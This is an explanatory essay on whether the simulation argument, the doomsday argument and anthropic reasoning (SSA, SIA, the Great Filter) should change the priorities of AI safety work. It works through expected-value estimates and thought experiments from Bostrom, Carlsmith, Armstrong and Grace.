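# Why the simulation and doomsday arguments have barely changed AI safety priorities

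## What would these arguments have to overturn?

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage of very advanced technology; civilisations at that stage almost never run many simulations of their own past; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. This simulation argument gives no way to choose among the three claims, so it does not by itself establish that we live in a simulation.

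The doomsday argument is that if an enormous number of people were still to come, we would be among the very earliest humans, which would be surprising, so we should put more weight on futures in which far fewer people are still to come.

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. A good part of the case for it rests on beliefs about the very long-term future, which both arguments challenge. In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) reports that philosophically minded effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources) count such arguments among the objections they take most seriously. The movement's best-known books on the long-term future devote little space to them.

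### The long-term case for working on AI risk

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives an early and influential argument for the strong view, starting with an estimate of how many people the reachable universe could support.

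Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would therefore forgo about 10³⁸ lives. He also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could hold a mind. It assumes ten billion biological humans per star, which still comes to more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay.

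Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian should focus on minimising existential risk rather than on settling space sooner. An existential risk is the risk of an event that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Since ten million years is one per cent of a billion, cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

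Besides the moral premise that future lives count, the reasoning needs two factual ones: that we are very early in a long history, and that we can affect what follows. The fullest defence of both is *The case for strong longtermism*, a 2021 working paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. To support the first premise, they note that recorded history is 5,000 years old, that a typical mammal species would have more than 200,000 years left at our age, and that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. Their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as other mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Even a small credence in the largest scenarios dominates the average, so they take 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of future lives. They also use estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴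 for readers who distrust speculation about space and digital minds.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable long before they reach the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer by pointing to what they call persistent states, conditions that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligent AI that has seized power may be another, since such a system would not age and could copy itself. If people today can change the odds of the world ending up in one such state rather than a better one, the effect does not fade.

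They then suppose that there is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending would then lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. They compare this with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100 in the near term.

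| Expected number of future beings | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk | Multiple of the figure for bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 |

These inputs are guesses, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. On these rough figures, AI safety spending would be only as cost-effective as bednets if the expected number of future people fell to about 25 billion, or two and a half centuries at ten billion lives a century. On the main estimate, an argument that made a vast future a thousand times less likely would still leave the expected number far above 25 billion.

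The case also faces ordinary objections. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers in this tradition have inflated the value of reducing such risk. He also worries that longtermism needs a "time of perils", in which danger is high now but will soon be very low, a point Carlsmith largely accepts. If danger stayed high, a later catastrophe would probably cut the future short anyway, and averting this one would gain only a little extra time. Carlsmith finds it plausible that we are in such a period, partly because of what advanced AI might do.

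Not everyone who works on AI risk relies on the long-term case. Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist regardless. If those people have no real prospect of living to enjoy a settled cosmos, each of them would lose perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so this utilitarian would still treat existential risk as very important, but no longer as the concern that outweighs all others. Someone who works on AI safety for the sake of people now alive would therefore keep most of their reason for doing so even if humanity's future was always going to be short.

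### Considerations that reverse a plan

Most new information adjusts a plan, but some overturns it. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), a talk given at Oxford, calls the second kind "crucial considerations" and illustrates it with a hiker who has a map and a compass. The hiker is working out how much water to pour away to travel lighter, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle may have been pointing anywhere, so the direction is in doubt and the reasoning about pace and weight no longer matters.

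A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that would overturn a plan's direction rather than just adjust it. Bostrom added that, for a utilitarian, it is one that drastically raises or lowers the expected value of working towards some broad intermediate goal. Here, that goal is reducing existential risk from AI. An argument could overturn it by showing that almost nothing is at stake in the far future, that the work does harm, or that something else matters much more.

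Crucial considerations can also come in sequence, each reversing the one before, which Bostrom called a deliberation ladder. His example was whether to vote. I should vote, to put the better candidate in office. But one vote almost never decides an election, so my time is better spent elsewhere. But millions of lives are at stake, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding the election justifies voting. But if the election is close enough for my vote to count, about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate, which suggests either that the candidates are about equally good or that voters' judgement, presumably including mine, is nearly worthless. Bostrom's full version has ten rungs and ends without a resolution. Someone who stops at any rung has little reason to think the next would not reverse their conclusion.

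He suspected that ladders are more common in this area than in daily life. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have had plenty of feedback on the results, but nobody has had feedback on how to improve the next billion years.

The slides for Bostrom's 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* list areas that might still hold crucial considerations, or pieces of them. "Simulation stuff" is the second entry, and "Anthropics" appears further down, on the same line as epistemic humility. The list also includes aliens, infinite ethics and the possible sentience of insects. Of the listed areas, Bostrom briefly discussed only insects and the possible moral status of subprocesses inside AI systems, then said that each area would fill a workshop. He did not explain what simulation or anthropics would change.

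### Reasoning from one's own existence

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. The term is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic. The doomsday argument is a direct application of this reasoning, but the field has no agreed rules, so the argument's conclusion depends heavily on which rule one chooses.

Carlsmith's thesis opens its discussion with a thought experiment. Someone wakes alone in a white room and reads on the wall that God tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, he made one person in a room like this. If it landed tails, he made a million people, each in such a room. If the message is true, how confident should the person be that the coin landed heads?

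Two rules give different answers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers with one's evidence they contain. If the coin landed tails, there are a million such observers, and if it landed heads, there is one, so the probability of heads falls from one in two to about one in a million. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of some class of observers, called the reference class. Here every member of that class wakes in a white room and reads the message, so the evidence is equally likely on heads or tails and the probability of heads stays at one in two.

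In symbols, let N be the number of observers in a possible world who have exactly one's own evidence, and R the number of observers in that world who belong to the reference class. Each rule gives the world a weight:

- SIA: prior probability × N
- SSA: prior probability × N / R

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them back into probabilities.

Carlsmith gives a case in which it is plainly wrong to keep the probability of heads at one half whatever one observes. God tosses a fair coin and makes ten people either way. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. A person who sees that their jacket is red has evidence for tails, since red was ten times likelier on tails, and both rules put heads at one in eleven.

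If the nine people in blue jackets are replaced with nine chimpanzees in a jungle, the probability of heads stays the same under SIA, because only observers with one's own evidence count. Under SSA it depends on whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class. If they do, the probability is again one in eleven, because on heads one would have expected to be a chimpanzee. If they don't, it goes back to one in two. There is no accepted principle for deciding who belongs, and Carlsmith finds the notion of a reference class objectionably mysterious. The same uncertainty applies to our descendants, who might include digital minds or genetically engineered successors.

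Carlsmith prefers SIA, and picked the coin toss because it is one of the worst cases for that view. SIA implies near-certainty about how a fair coin landed, on no evidence beyond having woken up, which is hard to accept. He thinks SSA leads to similarly extreme conclusions in other cases, and to some that are worse.

Under SSA, with a suitable reference class, the doomsday argument succeeds, and it gets stronger as the hypothesized future gets larger. It therefore threatens the long-term case more than an ordinary discount would, since positing more descendants no longer helps. SIA blocks this version of the argument but, as Carlsmith points out, has problems of its own. The simulation argument challenges both factual premises. If we live in a simulation, our descendants are less likely to fill a universe, because whoever runs the simulation would need a great deal of computing power to include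 them. Our actions may also matter through their effects on the world outside. Carlsmith leaves open whether any of this defeats longtermism or only lowers the expected value of acting on it. By Bostrom's definition, it would be a crucial consideration only if it defeated longtermism.

### What it would mean for the arguments to be inert

An argument can be interesting, hard to refute and taken seriously in discussion without changing anyone's funding, research or policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper on when to launch AI that far exceeds human ability, sorts the relevant considerations into "mundane" and "arcane", with anthropics and simulation theory in the second group. Bostrom calls the arcane considerations relevant and important but harder to grasp, and leaves them out so as not to obscure simpler points. This decision concerns the scope of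 one paper and leaves room for later work, but it is still notable because Bostrom originated the simulation argument.

An argument might have no effect on priorities because nobody believes it. People may enjoy the reasoning but suspect a mistake somewhere, as they do with a clever proof that one equals two. They should then give its conclusion a low probability, and the interesting disagreement is whether that probability is low enough to ignore when the stakes are this high.

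People may also believe the argument but not know how to act on it. Someone could think it fairly likely that we live in a simulation and have no idea whether the simulators would prefer us to build AI quickly, slowly or not at all. Setting the argument aside is then easier to defend, at least if more thought would not help. Bostrom's ladder is a reason for caution, because a recommendation that looks clear on one rung may be reversed on the next.

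The remaining possibility is that the argument supports what people are already doing. Carlsmith leans some way towards this view, suggesting that reflection on these topics may lead back to the familiar longtermist aim of reaching a wiser and more capable civilisation that can handle such questions better than we can. An argument that led there could be sound and important without changing any budget. Carlsmith makes an exception for simulation hypotheses, because if we live in a simulation, the wiser people we would be leaving the question to may never exist.

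## Does the doomsday argument give a reason to change AI priorities?

Writers usually credit the doomsday argument to the physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. But the paper they cite, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), doesn't contain the argument. Carter was writing about past evolution. Because intelligent life took a large share of the Sun's lifetime to appear on Earth, he inferred that its evolution included one or two very improbable steps. He came closest to the doomsday argument in the printed discussion after the talk, where he remarked that a man-made ecological disaster "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle", but had nothing directly to do with what he had presented.

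According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography, Carter conceived the argument but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989. Carter eventually wrote it down in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2006), basing it on giving comparable people in our civilisation comparable weight.

Leslie's version makes this a calculation based on birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) explains that Leslie treats one's own rank as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be. A low rank is then evidence that there will be few humans in total. The evidence against any long future is so strong that it would make the search for alien civilisations seem difficult or even futile.

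In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott counted years instead of people. If nothing is special about the present moment, there is a 95% chance that it falls within the middle 95% of humanity's lifespan. At the early end of that range, 2.5% of the time has passed and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave a 95% chance that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

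Gott later used the same rule to argue that human spaceflight, having a short past, may also have a short future, so we should try to found a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years. He also reported that the rule had worked for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with one case still open. To get that figure, he assumed that no leader would still be in office after the age of 100, which is ordinary knowledge that the rule leaves out. A rule can be right about 95% of a long list of cases and still be a poor guide to one case we know much more about.

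Gott's answer also depends on what one counts, which is a bigger problem for AI risk. If one counts years, his rule implies only about a 0.05% chance that humanity ends within the next century, half the figure that Greaves and MacAskill took as a minimum for an AI catastrophe. If one counts people, with about 100 billion so far and ten billion more in the next century, it gives about 9%. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) sets Gott's version aside because it rests on an unsupported intuition, and deals only with Leslie's. Leslie's version at least starts from whatever other evidence one has about humanity's prospects.

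### A worked example

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with two possible futures. In the short one, humanity dies out after about 200 billion people have lived. In the long one, 200 trillion people live. Suppose that ordinary evidence about risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI gives the short future a probability of 10% and the long one 90%.

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Dividing all these numbers by a billion turns the problem into one about an urn that holds either 200 numbered balls or 200,000. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is number 100. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 200 from the small urn and 1 in 200,000 from the large one, so the draw is a thousand times more likely if the urn holds 200 balls.

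Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class, one's birth rank is a random draw from 1 to N, where N is the total number of humans who will ever live. Given that rank, the probability of each possible N is proportional to its prior probability divided by N, provided that N is at least as large as the rank.

| | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of humans | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
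| Probability on ordinary evidence | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of having one's own birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Odds before the update | 1 | 9 |
| Odds after the update | 1,000 | 9 |
| Probability after the update | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their exact birth rank. Carlsmith points out that they only need to know they aren't any of the people who would live later on. Ordinary evidence still counts, but it would have to favour the long future by about a thousand to one just to make it as likely as the short one.

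### More work on AI risk, or less?

Someone who accepts this calculation now thinks catastrophe is much more likely, which sounds like a reason to work harder on preventing it. But they also think much less is at stake, because the number of people they expect still to come has fallen from about 180 trillion to about 1.9 trillion, a factor of nearly 100.

Imagining a larger future can't restore the stakes, because the doomsday update against it grows in proportion. Each possible future contributes its size times its updated probability to the expected total, and the size cancels out, leaving a contribution proportional to its prior probability alone. In this example, the expected total can never exceed 2 trillion people, which is the short future's 200 billion divided by its 10% prior probability. The total is 1.98 trillion if the long future holds 200 trillion people, and almost exactly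 2 trillion if it holds 10²⁴.

The effect on spending can be estimated from Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion of well-aimed work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If such a catastrophe is what would make the future short, and a long future would hold 200 trillion people, then on ordinary evidence the work gains about 200 lives per $100.

If we run the whole doomsday calculation twice, once supposing that the work goes ahead and once supposing that it doesn't, and compare the results, this figure falls to about 20 lives per $100, a tenth of its original value. A quicker method gives 2,000 lives per $100, because catastrophe is now ten times likelier and work that averts the same share of catastrophes therefore saves ten times as many lives. This method assumes that the work is as likely to succeed as before. But success would lead to a vast future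 and place us among the very first humans, which is improbable under SSA.

This comparison uses *evidential* decision theory, in which one picks the act that would be the best news. In *causal* decision theory, one picks the act with the best effects, and the result is stranger because the value of the work depends on whether one expects to do it. A person who is sure they won't do the work should value it at about 2,000 lives per $100, while a person who is sure they will should value it at about 2. So even among people who fully accept the doomsday argument, the value of AI safety work may rise tenfold or fall a hundredfold.

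The evidential figure seems the most sensible of these, and it stays at about 20 lives per $100 however large the long future is. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which assumes 10²⁴ future people, is that AI safety work saves a trillion lives per $100. The update removes nearly all of that advantage, although 20 lives is still 800 times their figure for malaria nets. It is less clear whether to trust the remaining benefit, because with a future of 10²⁴ people, all of it comes from a chance of about two in a trillion that such a future happens.

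The effect on people alive now is different, because even the "short" future is long by the standards of AI policy. At ten billion births a century, another 100 billion people would take a thousand years to be born. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a forum post, similarly says that for much of history, given the number of people so far and the rate of growth, the argument would have put doomsday very far off.

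A third possibility is that humanity dies out this century, after 110 billion people have lived. If this has a prior of 10%, the thousand-year future 10% and the vast future 80%, the SSA update raises the probability of extinction this century to about 64% and that of the thousand-year future to 35%, and lowers that of the vast future to 0.3%. SSA counts only weakly against work that gets humanity through this century if humanity then dies out a thousand years later, because our birth rank is less than twice as likely in the shorter of those two histories. Moving one percentage point of prior probability from extinction this century to the thousand-year future lowers the updated chance of extinction this century by nearly five points.

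A person who accepts the doomsday argument therefore has some reason to give more priority to protecting people alive now and their near descendants. Much AI safety work protects these people, if the danger from AI is close. Plans for governing a civilisation spread across the galaxy would lose the most priority.

### Does the argument bear on AI in particular?

The calculation uses only numbers of people, so it treats asteroids, engineered viruses, AI and a slow decline in births the same if they lead to the same total. If AI accounts for half of the original 10%, it accounts for half of the 99% afterwards. The update may raise the priority of existential risk as a whole, but it gives no reason to move money from pandemics to AI or the other way round.

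Unlike an asteroid, AI might leave successors. Suppose an AI system takes over, humanity dies out, and trillions of conscious digital minds follow. If the reference class includes only humans, this future is short, so the update makes it more likely. Including digital minds in the class makes the future long, so the update makes it less likely, as it does for a galaxy full of humans. Someone who preferred the wider class would worry less about this kind of AI takeover and relatively more about disasters that leave nobody behind.

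The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* develops a related argument that is more relevant to AI because it concerns influence rather than birth order. People who work on existential risk tend to believe that each of us has some chance of decisively shaping humanity's long-run future. If that future turns out to be enormous, we are among the most influential people who will ever live, which would be surprising. We should therefore become more confident that no such future is coming. Mogensen thinks this reasoning survives even if the original doomsday argument fails. He also thinks we can avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long run.

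Either response weakens the long-term case for AI safety, since that case needs both a large future and a good chance of influencing it. But the surprise depends on how strong the evidence for our influence is. If people ever build AI more capable than themselves, somebody has to be alive when it happens, and good, specific evidence that it is about to happen can outweigh a general expectation of being unimportant.

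### How SIA removes the update

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible future by the number of people in it who have exactly my evidence, which includes the fact that only about 100 billion people have lived before me. One person has that evidence in the short future and one in the long future, so the probabilities stay at 10% and 90%, and the expected number of people to come stays at about 180 trillion.

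The same result also follows in two steps. The long future contains a thousand times as many people as the short one, so my existing at all favours it by a thousand to one. Finding that I am early then favours the short future by a thousand to one, and the two factors cancel. Described this way, SIA can look as if it were designed to cancel an unwelcome conclusion. Carlsmith prefers the direct version, which counts only people with one's own evidence and makes no large adjustment in either direction.

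SIA also departs from the ordinary picture of the future in some ways. Carlsmith notes that it supports the warning that whatever stops civilisations from spreading through space may still lie ahead of us, and that it favours the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. But on the question of what our birth rank tells us, SIA leaves the probability of a short future at 10%, while the other rule raises it to 99%.

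### The case against SSA

Carlsmith objects to SSA partly because of its reference class. He asks what rules out a class made up of himself, Winston Churchill, the pigs who acted in the film *Babe* and five distant aliens. That class is obviously arbitrary, but "humans" may be arbitrary too, since one could instead choose primates or all beings of roughly human intelligence.

Counting only people with exactly one's own evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Those people would be the whole reference class in every world that contains any of them, so nothing they observed could help them tell those worlds apart. Bostrom's best reply is to compare reference classes with prior probabilities. Reasonable people also start from different priors, but strong evidence brings their views together, and perhaps some anthropic conclusions will likewise hold on most reasonable reference classes. The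 doomsday argument's conclusion doesn't seem to be one of them, because if the class also includes a quadrillion aliens, whose number doesn't depend on our fate, the factor of 1,000 in the worked example shrinks to 1.2.

Carlsmith's other main objection concerns future coin tosses. In the example, the only person in existence wears a red jacket, and God is about to toss a fair coin. God will create a million more people in blue jackets if it lands tails, and nobody if it lands heads. Under SSA, the person in red should be almost certain that the coin will land heads, because if it were going to land tails, they would have expected to be in a blue jacket. The doomsday argument uses the same reasoning, with later generations in place of the people in blue jackets.

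The problem gets worse if the person can choose when to create the extra people. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a puppy, and a button that would create a trillion people in blue jackets. The person in red resolves to press the button unless the boulder swerves. Even if boulders swerve this way only once in a million times, the trillion-fold factor makes it about a million times more likely that this one will swerve than that it won't. Someone who combined SSA with evidential decision theory would even pay for access to the button. Carlsmith calls this a kind of telekinesis, and it is hard to believe that resolving to create people could make a boulder swerve.

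Bostrom tries to avoid such results by letting a person's reference class depend on what they know. Once a person sees that their jacket is red, their class includes only people who know they have red jackets, and the colour no longer favours either side of the coin. Carlsmith answers with a case in which God makes a million people however the coin lands, but gives them all red jackets on heads and only one of them a red jacket on tails. Here a red jacket is strong evidence for heads, as Bostrom accepts, but the narrow class would leave the probability of heads at one half. Bostrom would therefore need the narrow class in the first case and a wider one in the second, though the cases are nearly the same.

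Two more cases, which Carlsmith adapts from earlier work, test whether it matters if the other people were killed or never created. In the first, God makes ten people in darkness, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and then tosses a coin. On heads he kills those in blue, and on tails he kills the one in red. In the second, he tosses the coin first and creates only the person in red on heads, or only the nine in blue on tails. Someone alive in the dark after the toss seems to know the same thing in both cases, and under SIA the chance that they are wearing red is 10% in both. Under SSA it is 10% if the others were killed and 50% if they were never created.

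### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have two theories of the universe, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is a trillion times likelier. If they run the experiment anyway and the result favours the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher still considers the larger universe a million times likelier.

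Many philosophers think this result decisively refutes SIA. Carlsmith agrees that it is a bad result but argues for accepting it anyway. His first reason is that people who use SSA are presumptuous too. Suppose we know that we live at the centre of the universe, and two theories differ only in how many observers live further out. None of those observers has our evidence, so SIA favours neither theory, and a philosopher who uses it waits for the experiment. A philosopher who uses SSA is already nearly certain that the universe is the smaller one. The doomsday argument is presumptuous in the same way, since it reaches near-certainty about human extinction from the armchair.

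Carlsmith's other reason comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the probability of heads is one third under SIA and one half under SSA with her possible wakings as the reference class.

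In the argument for one third that Carlsmith finds most compelling, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, and ring a bell an hour later only if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. At first the four combinations of day and coin are equally likely. If no bell rings, she can rule out Tuesday and heads, which leaves three equally likely combinations, one of them with heads. It would be odd if her answer changed because the researchers had let her sleep through that waking instead of ringing a bell. But by the same reasoning, if tails led to a trillion wakings instead of two, she should be almost certain of tails. The presumptuous philosopher reasons in the same way about physics. Carlsmith doubts that any attractive theory could accept one third and avoid these extreme conclusions.

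This defence shows that presumptuousness alone can't decide between the two rules. The telekinesis cases also seem worse than anything in the philosopher's story, because they involve ordinary objects whose behaviour we understand well. The best reply is that if twice as many observers make a hypothesis twice as likely, we should be certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, whatever astronomers find. Carlsmith accepts that SIA probably leads to this certainty, and that there is then no settled way to compare infinite universes. SSA also has trouble with infinite universes, because it requires dividing one infinite number by another, but it doesn't favour them in the first place.

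Neal tries to avoid both rules by conditioning on every detail of what one remembers and perceives, and leaving out any question of which observer one is. A larger universe is more likely to contain somebody with precisely those memories, so this method usually gives the same answers as SIA and also blocks the doomsday argument. It fails if the universe is so large that it contains exact duplicates of everyone. Neal ignores such universes, but Carlsmith, following other critics, sees no justification for doing so.

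Because the debate between SSA and SIA is unsettled, a reasonable person will divide their confidence between them. Suppose someone thinks the two rules are equally likely and averages their results. The expected number of people to come is then about 91 trillion, roughly half the original 180 trillion. With 90% confidence in SSA, it is still about 20 trillion. The estimate falls by close to a hundredfold only if someone is nearly certain of both SSA and a reference class that suits the argument. Carlsmith warns that the right way to combine anthropic theories may be more complicated than averaging. But if averaging is roughly right, then for most people the doomsday argument adjusts the long-term case without overturning it, so it isn't a crucial consideration.

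### Choosing without a probability

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to avoid the dispute. In his proposal, an agent keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds but doesn't assign a probability to being any particular copy. The agent treats the choices of identical copies as linked and asks which choice would be best if all of them made it.

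Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate rooms on tails. It then offers to sell each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should they be willing to pay for it?

If the coupon costs £*x*, one person loses £*x* on heads, and two people each gain £(1 − *x*) on tails. A total utilitarian adds up the gains and losses, so they value the coupon at ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or 1 − 1½*x*, which is positive below 67p. An average utilitarian divides by the number of people, which cancels the doubling on tails. They value the coupon at ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or ½ − *x*, and buy it only below 50p.

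The most a selfish person will pay depends on what they count as themselves. They might care only about their own body. There is a quarter chance that the coin lands heads and the machine creates them, a quarter chance that it lands heads and creates the other body, and a half chance of tails. They lose *x* in the first case, don't care about the second and gain 1 − *x* in the third, so they buy at any price below 67p. They might instead identify with whichever person exists on heads, since that person is psychologically identical to them. They would then lose *x* on heads whichever body the machine creates, so they buy only below 50p.

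| What the person cares about | Highest price | Same bet as a simple bettor who uses |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 67p | SIA |
| Average welfare | 50p | SSA |
| Their own body only | 67p | SIA |
| Themselves, including whoever exists on heads | 50p | SSA |

The buyers all agree that the coin was fair, but they pay different prices because they want different things. The disagreement between SSA and SIA thus becomes one about values. If an average utilitarian also cares about many bystanders, the most they will pay rises from 50p towards 67p, just as adding outsiders to a reference class moves the results of SSA towards those of SIA.

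Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher in the same way. A total utilitarian philosopher should bet on the larger universe even at very poor odds, because a vast number of copies there make the same bet and all win. This is no stranger than betting on any outcome that multiplies one's winnings. A selfish philosopher of the kind who bets like SSA gets a single payout either way and should bet at even odds, and neither philosopher has to be certain about physics to bet this way.

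For the doomsday argument, Armstrong sets up a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event occurs that secures humanity's survival, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. With the figures from the worked example, each event has a probability of 90%, and there are 200 trillion people if humanity survives and 200 billion if it doesn't. A total utilitarian values the coupons equally, because £1 adds the same amount to the total whatever the population. An average utilitarian values the second coupon about 101 times as much, because it can pay out even if humanity doesn't survive, when £1 is divided among fewer people and raises the average a thousand times as much.

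An average utilitarian who believes the chance of survival is 90% seems, to an observer, to put it at 0.9%, the figure the doomsday argument would give. Armstrong calls this apparent fear of doom a quirk of their preferences, and concludes that nobody has reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

The astronomical case for AI safety appeals most to total utilitarians, because they count every additional happy life as a gain. On Armstrong's approach, they should keep using the original 10% and 90%, so the doomsday argument has the least effect on the people whose plans it seemed to threaten. Average utilitarians, on the same approach, act as if doom were near, but they never valued a larger population in itself.

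His approach also exposes an easy mistake, which is to count the second copy twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. Suppose a person in the coupon case uses SIA, and so puts tails at two thirds. If they also double the gain on tails because two of them are buying, their average gain from buying at price *x* seems to be ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x*, and they will pay up to 80p. But at 75p they lose 75p on heads and gain a total of 50p on tails, so on average they lose money. Before the toss, they would have wanted all their copies to refuse. As Armstrong observes, one can generally get the right price either by using SIA and counting only one's own bet, or by using SSA and counting everybody's. Similarly, when thinking about large futures, someone who has already used SIA to favour worlds with many people in their position shouldn't also multiply the value of acting by the number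 of those people.

Armstrong's results are firmest for identical copies, who are bound to choose alike. People with different aims would first have to agree on how to share the gains from acting together, and he leaves that problem open. Carlsmith also objects that a theory of betting doesn't tell us what to believe. Someone who asks whether humanity will last another thousand years wants to know what will happen, not which bets to make. Carlsmith would form beliefs first and then decide how to act on them. For a total utilitarian deciding how much to spend on AI safety, though, SIA and Armstrong's approach both imply that birth rank gives no reason to change the budget they had before they heard of the doomsday argument.

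## Does the absence of visible aliens say anything about AI risk?

SIA stops our birth rank from counting as evidence of doom, but it leads to a different warning once we consider other civilisations. Humanity seems to have some chance of spreading through space, yet the space around us looks dead. So something must make it very rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that visibly settles space. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle in *The Great Filter* (1998). The filter could be a single near-impossible step, such as the origin of life, or several unlikely ones.

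If all the hard steps are behind us, we have been lucky and the empty sky gives us no reason to worry. If some lie ahead, most civilisations that reach our stage fail soon afterwards, and ours probably will too. Hanson (2010) notes in *Beware future filters* that we can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. The odds against any one star doing so must be very roughly 10²⁰ to one. If even a tenth of that filter, or two of the twenty powers of ten, lies ahead, our chance of spreading is below 1%.

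The absence of visible aliens is, by itself, little evidence about where the filter is. As *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out, scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, so we were always quite likely to find ourselves alone. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that civilisations are rare, 40% that they are common and spread visibly, and 10% that they are common but destroy themselves before spreading. Seeing an empty sky rules out the second possibility and raises the third only from 10% to 17%.

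### How SIA puts the filter ahead

Katja Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, found a much larger effect by adding anthropic reasoning. Her argument is easiest to see by comparing two possible universes, using invented counts. In both, exactly one civilisation spreads through space, so the sky looks equally empty to all the others.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
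| Civilisations that reach our stage | 2 | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that then spread | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of spreading, from our stage | 50% | 0.1% |
| Probability before SIA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after SIA | 0.2% | 99.8% |

SIA favours the late-filter universe by 500 to one because that universe contains 500 times as many civilisations in our position. This lowers our chance of spreading from about 25% to 0.2%.

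A late filter, unlike the long future in the doomsday argument, would mean that more civilisations reach our stage, and so that more people have evidence like ours.

Hanson had relied on SIA to reject the doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News*, he accepted Grace's result and said he was drastically raising his estimate of existential risk. He also became far more eager to improve refuges, where some people might survive a global disaster.

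Grace also reached pessimistic conclusions with other rules. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, she reports that Neal's method points to a filter ahead. So does SSA if the reference class includes people who come after us, which is basically the doomsday argument. She concludes that we should raise our estimate of extinction risk if we think one of these rules is right.

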